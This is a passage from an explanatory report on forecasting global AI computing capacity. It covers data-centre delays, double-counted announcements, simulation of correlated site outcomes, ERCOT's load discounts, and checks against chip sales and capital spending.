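The real market falls between these cases, because companies don't share one pool of chips and buildings. A forecaster can use a displaced fraction d, the share of the late building's chips that run elsewhere during the delay. The world total is then lower by (1 − d) × C until the delay ends, where C is the late building's planned capacity. The first Microsoft building in the Abilene expansion should hold 738,000 H100e. If it were six months late and d were 50%, the world total would be 369,000 H100e lower during that time.

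Meta seems to have been short of powered buildings in 2026. At Prometheus, the six finished tents that may have to wait until 2028 for a power plant should hold about 175,000 H100e, or roughly 69,000 B300s. But Meta has other places to put B300s. According to Epoch AI's log, Meta's sites at Los Lunas and Aiken together gained about 41,000 of them between 26 October and 5 November. There is no evidence that these chips were meant for Prometheus, but the additions show that Meta could use many of the tents' chips elsewhere. A shortage of chips would instead leave racks unused, like those around Huawei's Horinger site.

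A shortage of either chips or powered buildings can raise the price of computing capacity, so a high price doesn't show which is scarce. SpaceX mentioned a "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity" in its letter to regulators, but either shortage would make its running chips easy to rent out.

Displacement can also change the developers' shares. If the owner already has the chips, it will probably put them in another of its buildings, and its share will stay the same. If the manufacturer has not yet delivered them, it may sell them to another company, whose share then rises.

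A shortage of powered buildings appears as a longer lag between sale and operation in a forecast based on chip sales, and as later start dates in one based on sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that 69% of it was running. The 69% comes from an assumed lag of about one quarter, not from a count of idle chips. With a lag of two quarters, about 55% would be running, and running compute would fall from 3.4 million to 2.7 million H100e. A forecast that combines chip sales with site data should apply the delay only once.

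### When a late building opens with newer chips

A building's power supply limits how many chips it can hold, and newer chips usually do more arithmetic per megawatt. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the figures for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and for the Blackwell chips in GB200 servers.

| Chips | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per MW | Capacity of a 100 MW building |
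|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 | 68,800 |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 | 121,000 |

If a delay moves a 100 MW building from Hopper to GB200, the building opens with 1.76 times the planned capacity. It still has to make up for the lost time. The late building will have done as much computing as the original plan when the time since the original opening date reaches:

delay × 1.76 ÷ (1.76 − 1), or about 2.3 × delay

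A building that opens one year late catches up in total compute about 28 months after its planned opening date. A forecast for the next twelve months should therefore count the delay as a loss, even if the building eventually supplies more compute than it would have on schedule.

The step from Blackwell to Rubin may be even larger. The Abilene expansion has 2,200 H100e per MW in Epoch AI's July estimate, and the second phase at Cedar Rapids has 2,540 in its November estimate. Epoch AI assumes Rubin chips in both, so the figure for this generation is still uncertain. But a newer chip does not always have a higher 8-bit speed. insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) reported a design of up to 50,000 GB200 chips per building. Epoch AI now lists B300s in six of the eight buildings, with about 127,000 H100e in each, the same as in the two buildings with B200s.

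An upgrade may not happen if the owner has already bought the chips, or if the contract specifies the chip or its maker. The owner is likely to have bought the chips already if the building is late only because of its power supply. Babu and Singh report that Nvidia stepped in at the Abilene expansion to make sure the buildings would use its chips rather than those of its competitor AMD.

A building designed for Hopper may also lack enough cooling per rack for GB200. Plans are easier to change before construction. According to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, OpenAI may have left the expansion because it wanted sites suited to newer chips. But Crusoe is designing Microsoft's buildings on the same land for the next generation of racks, so the location was not the obstacle.

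A spreadsheet that infers the chip type from the opening date will automatically upgrade the chips if a delay pushes that date into the next chip generation. The forecaster should allow this only if the owner has probably not bought the chips yet and the cooling can handle the new racks. Otherwise, the forecaster should keep the old chips or assign a probability to each type. When chips are scarce, an upgrade raises the site's forecast compute but not the world total, because the newer chips would otherwise have run at another site.

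### Counting the same gigawatts twice

Several companies can announce the same building. Construction Owners described an early plan for Stargate Abilene in which Crusoe would build the campus and lease it to Oracle, Oracle would sublease it to Microsoft, and OpenAI would use it. All four could truthfully have included the campus in their totals.

The announcements about Abilene still overlap. Converge Digest reports that Crusoe has 4.9 GW of contracted capacity, including both Abilene campuses.

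| Announced figure | Capacity (GW) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate programme | 10 | The 1.2 GW campus for OpenAI |
| Crusoe's contracted capacity | 4.9 | Both Abilene campuses |
| Whole Abilene site | 2.1 | Both Abilene campuses |
| Microsoft's new campus | 0.9 | The expansion only |

These figures add up to 17.9 GW, but they count some capacity more than once. Crusoe's 4.9 GW already includes the whole Abilene site and Microsoft's campus, and the 1.2 GW campus is also part of Stargate. Counting all capacity only once gives at most 13.7 GW, and less if Crusoe's other contracts include more Stargate sites.

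The 2.1 GW also does not measure IT power, although news reports have called it "computing capacity". Epoch AI estimates 824 MW of IT power for the first campus and 672 MW for the second, or about 1.5 GW together.

AI companies' lists of deals also lead to double counting. In May 2026, Anthropic listed agreements for up to 5 GW with Amazon and 5 GW with Google and Broadcom, along with deals stated only in dollars. Adding these to Amazon's and Google's own building plans would count many of the same data centres twice. Planned capacity can also include capacity that is already running. In October 2026, the 1,022 MW of IT power planned for Prometheus included 471 MW already running.

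A forecast should give each physical building one row, identified by its location, with columns for the developer, chip owner and user. The world total is the sum of the rows, and a company's announcement changes it only if the forecaster can match the announcement to a building or add a new one. Each AI developer's share is calculated from the user column. For example, Epoch AI counts chips that Anthropic rents from Google towards Anthropic's capacity, not Google DeepMind's.

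## How are uncertain site forecasts added into a total?

Adding up the planned capacity of every site on a list gives the total if every project opens on time. That is close to the highest total the list allows, so it is a poor central estimate. Suppose a list has 99 phases and each has a 90% chance of being open by a given date, independently of the others. On average 89 will be open, and all 99 will be open in only about one case in 34,000. Early openings don't offset the delays, because a project can be years late but rarely opens more than a few months early.

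Texas shows how large the bias can get. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, collects requests for future power from local transmission companies, and describes the sum of these requests as "not a prediction of what will be built". ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives an unadjusted peak demand of 367,790 MW in 2032. *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the highest demand so far was 91,308 MW, on 22 July 2026. A week after that record, ERCOT's chief executive said he expected about 175,000 MW in 2032, less than half of the unadjusted figure.

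A better total starts with the probability that each phase is open. Sites missing from the list need a separate correction.

### Simulating the total

Each phase needs three inputs: a chance of never opening (q), a distribution of start dates, and a distribution of capacities. If G(t) is again the probability that a phase which does open will open by date t, the average total is:

Average total at date t = sum over all phases of (1 − q) × G(t) × average capacity

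This needs only a spreadsheet, as long as a phase's capacity does not depend on when it opens. The range around the average is harder to calculate, because every combination of open and unopened phases gives a different total. Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026), in *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*, treat each proposed data centre as a yes-or-no outcome with its own probability and calculate the probability of every combination. Five projects have 32 combinations, but 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹. A forecaster with a long list therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a large random sample of outcomes instead of listing them all:

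1. Give each phase one row, with its location, chip owner, chip type and power supply as well as the three inputs.
2. Draw the events that affect many phases at once, such as a late chip generation or a state-wide halt to grid connections.
3. For each phase, draw whether it ever opens, using a probability that depends on the shared events.
4. If it opens, draw a date for the building and a date for the power supply, and take the later one. Phases that depend on the same power plant get the same date for that plant.
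5. Draw the phase's IT power and chip type, and convert them into H100e. Use one draw for any assumption that several phases share, such as the speed of a new chip.
6. For each month in the forecast, add up the capacity of all phases that have opened. If chips are scarce, limit the total to the chips delivered by then.
7. Repeat steps 2–6 about 10,000 times. For each month, report the average and the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the totals.

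In step 4, the forecaster should draw each date once per run and use it for every month. If the forecaster drew a new date for each month, a building could open in March and be missing again in April.

The simulation is needed because adding up the sites' own percentiles can misstate the total. If five sites of equal size each have a 40% chance of being open, each site's median is zero, so the medians add up to zero, even though the average total is two sites.

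### Five sites of 1 million H100e

If five sites are each planned at 1 million H100e and each has a 50% chance of opening by the end of the year, the plans add up to 5 million H100e, but the expected total is 2.5 million. These example sites are about as large as the five largest on Epoch AI's list of 30 November 2026, which had 4.85 million H100e between them.

The spread depends on whether the sites tend to succeed or fail together. For sites with capacity Cᵢ, probability pᵢ of being open and correlation ρᵢⱼ between sites i and j, the variance of the total is:

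Variance = Σ Cᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ Cᵢ Cⱼ √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

The first sum has one term for each site and the second has one for each pair. In the example, the five sites contribute 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 and the ten pairs contribute 2 × 10 × 0.25 × ρ = 5ρ. If the outcomes are independent, the variance is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.12 million H100e. A correlation of 0.4 raises the variance to 3.25 and the standard deviation to 1.80 million.

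A simple way to produce a correlation of 0.4 is to suppose that half of all years are good for construction and half are bad. Each site has an 82% chance of opening in a good year and an 18% chance in a bad one. Each site's average chance is still 50%, but the distribution of the total is very different.

| Sites open at year end | Total (million H100e) | Probability if independent | Probability at a correlation of 0.4 |
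|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 15.6% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 15.6% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 18.1% |

Correlation makes it almost six times as likely that no site opens, and almost six times as likely that all five do. Totals near the average become the least likely. A forecaster who reports only "2.5 million" leaves out both changes.

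Models with the same correlation between sites can give different distributions for the total. Suppose instead that in 40% of cases either all five sites open or none does, and that otherwise the sites are independent. The correlation is again 0.4, but the chance that none opens is 21.9% instead of 18.1%. It is therefore better to describe the shared cause than to enter only a coefficient.

Some simulation software also correlates hidden bell-curve variables and then turns them into yes-or-no outcomes, which weakens the correlation. In this example, entering 0.4 would give a standard deviation of 1.60 million and a correlation between openings of only 0.26. The forecaster would have to enter 0.59 to get a correlation of 0.4.

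### Why sites are late together

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of all data centres in the grid connection process before any of them could proceed. ERCOT stopped approving the start of grid power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. In a presentation to its regulator on 20 August, ERCOT (2026) counted 17 affected projects with a combined eventual peak demand of 6,608 MW. All 17 had finished every step except final approval. ERCOT planned to file its audit report on 10 December, a week before the regulator's next meeting.

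Construction progress at the 17 sites would not have predicted this pause. If a simulation gave each site an independent 10% chance of such a delay, all 17 would be delayed together with a probability of 10⁻¹⁷. A realistic simulation decides once per run whether the pause happens, and if it does, no affected phase can start before it ends. Fifteen of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list are in Texas, but ERCOT did not name the 17 projects, so a forecaster has to find out which phases still needed approval. For example, Epoch AI's date of 1 November for the last two buildings at Stargate Abilene is based on the pace of construction. If those buildings needed a new approval, the date is too early.

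Ordinary rules can have a similar effect. A large load in Texas must be included in one of ERCOT's quarterly stability studies before it can receive power, so missing one paperwork deadline can delay it by three months. ERCOT had 17 loads, totalling 6,874 MW, that might qualify for the November 2026 study and start in the second quarter of 2027.

Other shared causes are easier to miss:

- Several sites may be waiting for the same chip generation or the same power plant.
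- They may have the same customer, whose financial trouble would affect all of them.
- They may compete for electricians in the same labour market.
- The forecaster may have used the same wrong assumption for all of them, as with the speed of Rubin chips.

Because of the last cause, the forecaster's errors can be correlated even if the construction projects are not.

Correlation also limits how much uncertainty falls when capacity is spread over more sites. Suppose the 5 million H100e are spread over 50 small sites instead of five large ones. If the sites are independent, the standard deviation falls from 1.12 million to 0.35 million. At a correlation of 0.4, it falls only from 1.80 million to 1.60 million. A narrow range for a total of many sites usually means the forecaster has assumed independence. Dong and colleagues assume it explicitly, to isolate the effect of yes-or-no outcomes, and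 leave correlation for later work.

There is little data for estimating the correlation between sites, but a forecaster can choose a value by asking how much one site missing its deadline should change the forecast for another. In the five-site example, a correlation of 0.4 means that if one site misses the deadline, each other site's chance of missing it rises from 50% to 70%. That increase is plausible for two phases that need the same gas pipeline, but it seems too high for sites in different countries with different owners and chips.

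Uncertainty about the general rate of delay gives another estimate of the correlation between sites. Published estimates of the share of projects running late range from 30% to 65%. If a forecaster thinks the on-time rate for all sites is equally likely to be 35% or 70%, the outcomes at any two sites have a correlation of about 0.12. The standard deviation of the five-site total is then 1.36 million H100e. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore require strong shared causes of delay in addition to uncertainty about the average rate.

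### Competition for the same chips

A shortage can also make sites' outcomes negatively correlated. If there are not enough chips for every building, each site that fills its racks leaves fewer chips for the others. A crew of electricians that can work at only one of two sites has the same effect.

Suppose the five buildings open independently of one another, but only 3 million H100e of chips are available. If more than three buildings open, three chosen at random get the chips. The correlation between any two sites having working chips is then about −0.11, and the standard deviation of the total falls from 1.12 million to 0.84 million H100e.

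A negative correlation alone would leave the average at 2.5 million H100e, but the shortage reduces it to 2.28 million by ruling out the highest totals. At a correlation of 0.4 between openings, the average falls further to 1.93 million, because four or five buildings open together more often and the extra ones stand empty. The simulation should therefore limit the total directly in step 6 instead of using a negative correlation.

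The total chip supply is also uncertain. A factory problem would reduce the number of chips for every site, which makes the sites' compute positively correlated, while competition for the remaining chips makes it negatively correlated. A simulation that first samples the total chip supply and then divides it among the sites includes both effects.

### ERCOT's delay and discount factors

Grid planners face the same problem with requests for electricity, and they often use a simpler method. They move every project's start date back by a fixed time and count only a fixed percentage of its power. ERCOT introduced one of the best-documented versions in April 2025. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, describe three adjustments:

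| Adjustment | Applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start date moved back by 180 days | All new large loads | Loads due in 2022–2024 started about 220 days late on average |
| Load cut to 49.8% of the request | New data centres | Observed load of data centres due in 2022–2024 |
| Load cut to 55.4% | Projects backed only by an "officer letter" | Share of such load due in 2024 that was in service by February 2025 |

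An officer letter is a statement by an executive of the local power company that the company expects the load, even though the customer may not have signed a connection agreement. ERCOT (2025) multiplied the two percentages together. A 1,000 MW data centre with a contract and a start date of 1 January 2027 would count as 498 MW from 30 June 2027. With only an officer letter, it would count as 276 MW.

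Utility Dive reports that the adjustment reduced the state's total forecast load for 2030 from 208 GW to 138 GW. The consulting firm Ascend forecast 120 GW for the same year by assuming delays and a 55.4% success rate for proposed loads.

ERCOT has also changed the factors to suit the purpose of the forecast. For a cautious forecast of income from its administration fee, it used a delay of 365 days and cut officer-letter projects to 20%. The same 1,000 MW data centre with only an officer letter would then count as about 100 MW. In June 2025, ERCOT (2025) used less cautious factors for transmission planning. It counted contracted loads at 100% and removed the delay, but kept a discount on officer-letter projects. A forecaster who borrows ERCOT's discount therefore needs to know which forecast it came from.

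These factors are no longer the approved basis for ERCOT's long-term forecast. In May 2026 ERCOT offered its regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, two replacements. One was an updated success rate, based on computing loads due to start by 1 March 2026. The other was a count of projects that qualify as "base load" in Batch Zero, a new joint study of large connection requests. The commission chose the Batch Zero count on 18 June, according to ERCOT (2026).

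ERCOT did not drop the old factors at once. In July, it was still using the large loads from the 2025 adjusted forecast as a placeholder in its data for the national reliability assessment (ERCOT, 2026). The August audit then delayed the new count, and on 31 August ERCOT postponed even the provisional results (*Delayed Issuance of Batch Zero Conditional Classifications*, 2026).

### A threshold in place of a percentage

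The Batch Zero count sorts projects by readiness. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave preliminary figures as of 28 July 2026:

| Status | Projects | Load (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, type still to be decided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible for a share of the available grid capacity | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded, no technical model submitted | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

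Base load makes up only 13% of the 498 GW requested. Sorting projects by readiness uses information about each one that a flat percentage ignores. But a forecast that counts base load in full and leaves out the excluded projects still treats the former as certain and the latter as impossible.

A threshold can give absurd results. In the five-site example, counting every site with at least a 50% chance of opening gives a total of 5 million H100e, but raising the threshold to 51% gives zero. Dong and colleagues compared power-line plans based on all projects, on a threshold and on weighted scenarios. In their case studies, the weighted scenarios better balanced the cost of new lines against the risk of shortages, even when the assumed probabilities were somewhat wrong.

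### What the 49.8% measures

ERCOT's data centre discount probably measures the share of approved power that operating data centres use, rather than the share of planned data centres that are completed. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) lists data centres that already had power in February 2025. They had approval for 2,805 MW, and their highest observed load was 1,397 MW, or 49.8% of that.

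A later study for ERCOT, *Predicting the Unpredictable* by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Among data centres with at least four and a half years of electricity records, peak loads levelled off after about two years of operation at an average of 40–50% of the approved connection capacity.

A grid planner can leave out power that a site doesn't draw, but a compute forecaster needs to count chips, and a site can have all its chips while drawing much less than its approved maximum. Applying the 49.8% factor to Stargate Abilene's 1,176 MW of facility power would give 586 MW and leave about half of the chips that Epoch AI estimates are there out of the count.

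The 55.4% for officer-letter projects is closer to a completion rate, but it also reflects delays. A project due in December 2024 that opened in March 2025 would have counted as missing in February 2025. ERCOT then delayed the remaining load by 180 days, so it partly counted the same delays twice.

Both percentages also come from projects due between 2022 and 2024. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that these percentages fit later projects poorly. Many of the large requests in ERCOT's list were due between 2027 and 2032, and most of these had no identifying information that an analyst could check. These projects also had more time to run into problems.

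### Where the inputs come from

The chance that a project never opens, q, should depend on how far the project has advanced. ERCOT's Batch Zero requirements are a useful checklist for judging this. Depending on how a project qualifies, ERCOT may ask for proof that the developer controls the land, has ordered equipment with long delivery times, has signed building contracts, has a customer and has posted financial security. A forecaster can give a project with all of these a much lower q than one with only a press release, but the exact values remain a judgement until enough projects have succeeded or failed to estimate them.

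Rosenberg and colleagues show how to check a long list without studying every entry. They examined 41 of the 407 Texas sites in a commercial database and 40 of the 244 requests in ERCOT's log, a sample covering 55% of the capacity. They assessed each site's status, size, timing and likelihood of completion. For the database, they then extended the results to the remaining sites. Most of this work should go into large sites because they contribute most to the total.

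Each site's start date is estimated from its construction stage, as in a single-site forecast, using the full distribution of possible delays rather than just the average. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the time from the first use of grid power to the start of computing at six large AI data centres. The median was zero days, but the average was 248 and the 90th percentile was 800. Adding the average delay to every site would therefore have been wrong for most of them. Six sites are enough to show that an average can mislead, but too few to use these numbers directly.

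A forecaster can use Epoch AI's 80% ranges for the uncertainty in each site's size. If sizes are lognormally distributed, the range for IT power, a factor of 1.4 either way, gives a σ of 0.26, and the range for H100e at ordinary sites, a factor of 1.5 either way, gives a σ of 0.32. The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, by about 5% when σ is 0.32, so the forecaster has to decide which of the two the site estimate represents.

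### Which inputs matter most

Suppose the five buildings in the example all got their roofs on 20 May 2026. The median time from roof to operation is 225 days with a σ of 0.30, as in the earlier example of Amazon's Madison buildings. The median start date is then 31 December 2026, so each building has a 50% chance of being open by year end. The next table compares the inputs by changing one at a time, starting from independent outcomes and no chance of cancellation. Totals are in millions of H100e.

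| Change | Average, 31 December 2026 | Standard deviation, 31 December 2026 | Average, 30 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 1.12 | 4.88 |
| Median start 60 days later | 1.08 | 0.92 | 4.40 |
| 10% chance of never opening | 2.25 | 1.11 | 4.39 |
| Every site 20% smaller | 2.00 | 0.89 | 3.90 |
| Separate size errors, factor of 1.5 | 2.50 | 1.23 | 4.88 |
| One shared size error, factor of 1.5 | 2.50 | 1.43 | 4.88 |
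| Correlation of 0.4 between openings at year end | 2.50 | 1.80 | 4.88 |

The start date matters most when many buildings are due around the date of the forecast. A two-month delay reduces the December average by more than half, but the June average by only about 10%. The effects of cancellations and size errors don't shrink over time like this. A 10% chance of cancellation reduces the June average by about as much as the two-month delay.

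Correlation between site forecasts does not change the average total unless there is a limit such as chip supply. It affects the range of the total more than even a large error in site sizes does. Independent size errors mostly cancel out, so a forecaster gains more from checking an assumption that all sites share than from remeasuring one site's cooling units.

Rosenberg and colleagues' forecast for Texas is similarly sensitive to dates. Their high case moves projects a year earlier where possible. Their low case delays them by one to two years and adds some risk that they are never completed. The figures include cryptocurrency mines and are in GW of installed capacity.

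| Case | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Base | 14.7 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 44.8 |
| Low | 13.7 | 19.4 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

In 2027 the high case is twice the low case, but by 2030 they are almost equal. They converge because the analysis includes only projects known by 2025, most of which will have opened or failed by 2030. It leaves out any projects that developers announce later, so the small gap does not mean the 2030 forecast is precise.

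The cases also have no probabilities. Each one shifts every site in the same direction, which amounts to assuming that delays are very highly correlated. A simulation with independent delays would almost never produce the low case, so the two methods can give very different ranges from the same list of sites.

### When a flat discount is good enough

A flat discount works well for the average of a large group of similar projects. With 100 independent sites of equal size, each with a 50% chance of being open, the standard deviation is 10% of the average, so the discounted total is usually close. With five such sites, the standard deviation is 45% of the average. In the five-site example, each site contributes either 1 million H100e or nothing, so the actual total cannot equal the discounted total of 2.5 million.

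The discount also has to come from projects similar to the ones being forecast. ERCOT's percentages came from requests for grid power, many of them speculative, while Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started. Counting a campus with finished roofs at ERCOT's 27.6% would leave most of it out of the total, even though it is likely to open within a year.

The discount also has to fit the forecast date. In the sensitivity example, the right factor is 50% for the end of December and 98% for the end of June. A forecaster who wants a flat factor can calculate one for each date by dividing the simulated average by the sum of the plans, and update it when the list changes.

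Combining the two methods saves work. On Epoch AI's list of 30 November 2026, the five largest sites had 28% of the IT power, and the other 94 averaged about 120 MW each. A forecaster can simulate the largest sites phase by phase and apply a discount to the small ones as a group. The group's total still needs a range, and the simulation's industry-wide events should affect it too. Otherwise, the small sites would open on schedule even when a simulated chip shortage or halt to grid connections delays all the large ones.

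## How can the total be corrected for missing sites and checked against other evidence?

A simulation of listed sites gives the total for those sites only, and most of the world's AI chips are somewhere else. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its list's coverage at 46% of deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The simplest correction divides by that figure:

World total = capacity of listed sites ÷ coverage

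If the listed sites had 15 million H100e, the world total would be 33 million, with a range of 19 to 50 million from uncertainty about coverage alone. If the world total is lognormal, that range implies a σ of about 0.29. If the listed total had a σ of 0.15, the combined σ would be 0.33, so most of the uncertainty would come from the coverage estimate.

For the present date, however, the correction is circular. Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the list's capacity by an estimate of deployed chips, which it bases on chip sales. Dividing the list by its coverage therefore cancels the list and returns the estimate from chip sales:

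listed capacity ÷ (listed capacity ÷ deployed chips) = deployed chips

If Epoch AI had overestimated every site by 20%, its coverage figure would also be 20% too high, and the estimated world total would not change. A simulation that draws the site and coverage errors independently therefore produces too wide a range. The site list becomes useful in forecasts of future dates because it has information about when capacity will open.

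The coverage figure also applies to H100e, not megawatts. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so the missing sites probably have older chips that do less arithmetic per megawatt. Dividing the list's 15.7 GW of IT power by 0.46 gives 34 GW, which is probably below the world total.

To measure growth, a forecaster should compare the same set of sites at the start and end of the period, because a longer list does not always mean more construction. Epoch AI covered 13 sites in November 2025, all in the United States. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI compute. By December it had added 13 more sites, which raised coverage by only two percentage points.

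### Chip sales as an upper limit

The number of chips running can't exceed the number that manufacturers have made. Few manufacturers publish that number, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits the revenue from AI computing hardware among chip generations and divides each part by an average price, such as $33,000–42,000 for a GB200 chip. For Google's TPUs, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a model of what each chip costs to produce.

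This method can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its total chip count is 2% below Huang's, but its computing capacity is about 7% below because it undercounts Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e.

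Chip sales give a slightly imprecise limit because Epoch AI counts chips that are ready for installation, does not subtract retired ones, and leaves out some smaller manufacturers. The time between sale and operation is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Nvidia may also record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, which would make the lag longer.

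A forecaster can also check chip sales estimates against packaging output, one step earlier in production. The leading AI chips need advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process called CoWoS, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to calculate how much of each component a given number of chips must have used. If the chips in a sales estimate would have needed more packaging than TSMC could supply, the estimate is too high. The scarcest component limits how many chips can be made, and chip designs differ in how much of each component they need. The published estimates end in the fourth quarter of 2025, so a forecast for 2027 also needs an estimate of how fast the factories will expand.

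### A reconciliation for 30 November 2026

The next calculation compares the site list with chip sales. The five largest sites had 4.85 million H100e and averaged 1,100 H100e per MW. The other 94 sites had about 11.3 GW of IT power. Their chips are probably older on average, so the calculation assumes that these sites had between 840 (the figure for Google Omaha) and 1,100 H100e per MW.

The chip sales calculation starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts sales in the last quarter of that year at about 4.5 million. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the calculation assumes that this growth continued.

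| Step | Calculation | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest sites | Sum of Epoch AI's estimates | 4.9 |
| Other 94 sites | 11.3 GW × 840–1,100 H100e per MW | 9.5–12.4 |
| All listed sites | Sum | 14.3–17.3 |
| World total from sites | ÷ 0.46 | 31–38 |
| World total from sales, one-quarter lag | Chips sold by the end of August 2026 | 39 |
| World total from sales, two-quarter lag | Chips sold by the end of May 2026 | 30 |

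The two methods agree well, but they were bound to because the 46% coverage figure comes from chip sales. The agreement mostly confirms the conversion from power to H100e and the assumed growth in 2026. Dividing the listed capacity by the totals from sales gives coverage of 37–57%, well inside Epoch AI's interval.

Google's chips give a partial check on the assumed growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs totalling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure for the last quarter of 2025. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would also double the figure over three quarters. But TPUs were only about a fifth of the market, and Nvidia's sales matter much more.

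### Why a site list levels off

In June 2026, Epoch AI published the dates and capacities of 56 sites. The next table adds up the capacities by planned date, without adjusting for delays, and compares the sum with a world total that follows the sales trend one quarter later.

| Date | Listed sites (million H100e) | World total on the trend (million H100e) | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | 7.7 | 24 | 32% |
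| 1 January 2027 | 13.2 | 42 | 31% |
| 1 January 2028 | 27.4 | 108 | 25% |
| 1 January 2029 | 29.5 | 272 | 11% |

The listed capacity doubles during 2027 and then almost stops growing. No site has an opening date after April 2028. Six sites, including the Stargate campuses in Michigan and Milam County, are listed with zero capacity on every date, although nobody expects them to stay empty. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of a later version of the same data, levels off after 2029, a plateau described in its notes as "the edge of the dataset, not a forecast".

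Coverage is lower for later years because companies have not yet announced or started many of the buildings that will open in two or three years. Dividing a 2028 total by today's 46% coverage therefore gives too low a figure. Dividing by the percentages in the table's last rows would not correct the total either, because it would only return the trend.

A better correction comes from old versions of the list. At the start of 2028, a forecaster can divide the capacity that the June 2026 list showed for that date by the capacity actually running. This ratio is the coverage of an eighteen-month forecast, including the effect of delays, and the forecaster can use it to correct the next one. Epoch AI's list is too new to provide many of these ratios, and because so many sites were added in 2026, the early ratios will not apply well to later lists.

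### What the money can buy

Capital spending limits how much capacity companies can add. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. In May 2026, it expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. That would pay for about 26 GW, or 32 million H100e if each MW provides 1,210 H100e, as with GB200 servers. This is close to the roughly 33 million H100e that manufacturers would sell in 2026 on the 2.5-fold trend.

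The match is partly luck, because some of the spending pays for buildings that will open later and many of the chips are not GB200s. It is still useful evidence, because buyers report their spending separately from the revenue that sellers report. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cites a smaller estimate for 2025 that also fits, $318 billion in AI infrastructure investment, from the market research firm IDC. If this covers servers and networks but not buildings, it paid for 12 GW. About 13 million H100e were sold that year, or 1,090 H100e per MW, which is between the figures for Hopper and GB200.

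Spending is a less independent check on who owns the chips, because Epoch AI (2026) already used the spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to adjust its estimates of how many Nvidia chips each one bought. According to Epoch AI, these five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, so their accounts do cover most of the market.

For future years, a forecaster can calculate how much spending a given growth rate would require. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. For the computing power sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.5 ÷ 1.3, or 1.9-fold, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would reach $1.9 trillion in 2027 and $3.7 trillion in 2028, more than 3% of the world's current economic output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year.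 At that rate, the computing power sold would grow 1.7 × 1.3, or 2.2-fold, a year. IDC expects spending to grow more slowly, passing $1 trillion only by 2029.

Finance had probably not become the main limit on growth by late 2026. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at the five largest companies would exceed their cash flow from operations in the third quarter, after which they would need savings or outside money to keep expanding. But in August it concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier growth. A lack of money is therefore a better reason to lower a forecast for 2028 than one for 2027, because companies have already paid for much of the construction needed for 2027.

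### Extending past growth

The simplest alternative to a site-based forecast is to extend the growth of total computing capacity. This includes projects that nobody has announced, but the result depends on the growth rate chosen. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its newer estimate of 2.5-fold is for growth in quarterly chip sales and covers only the period since 2024. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100. The older growth rate includes that surge, so it is a poor guide to 2027.

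Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and might reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

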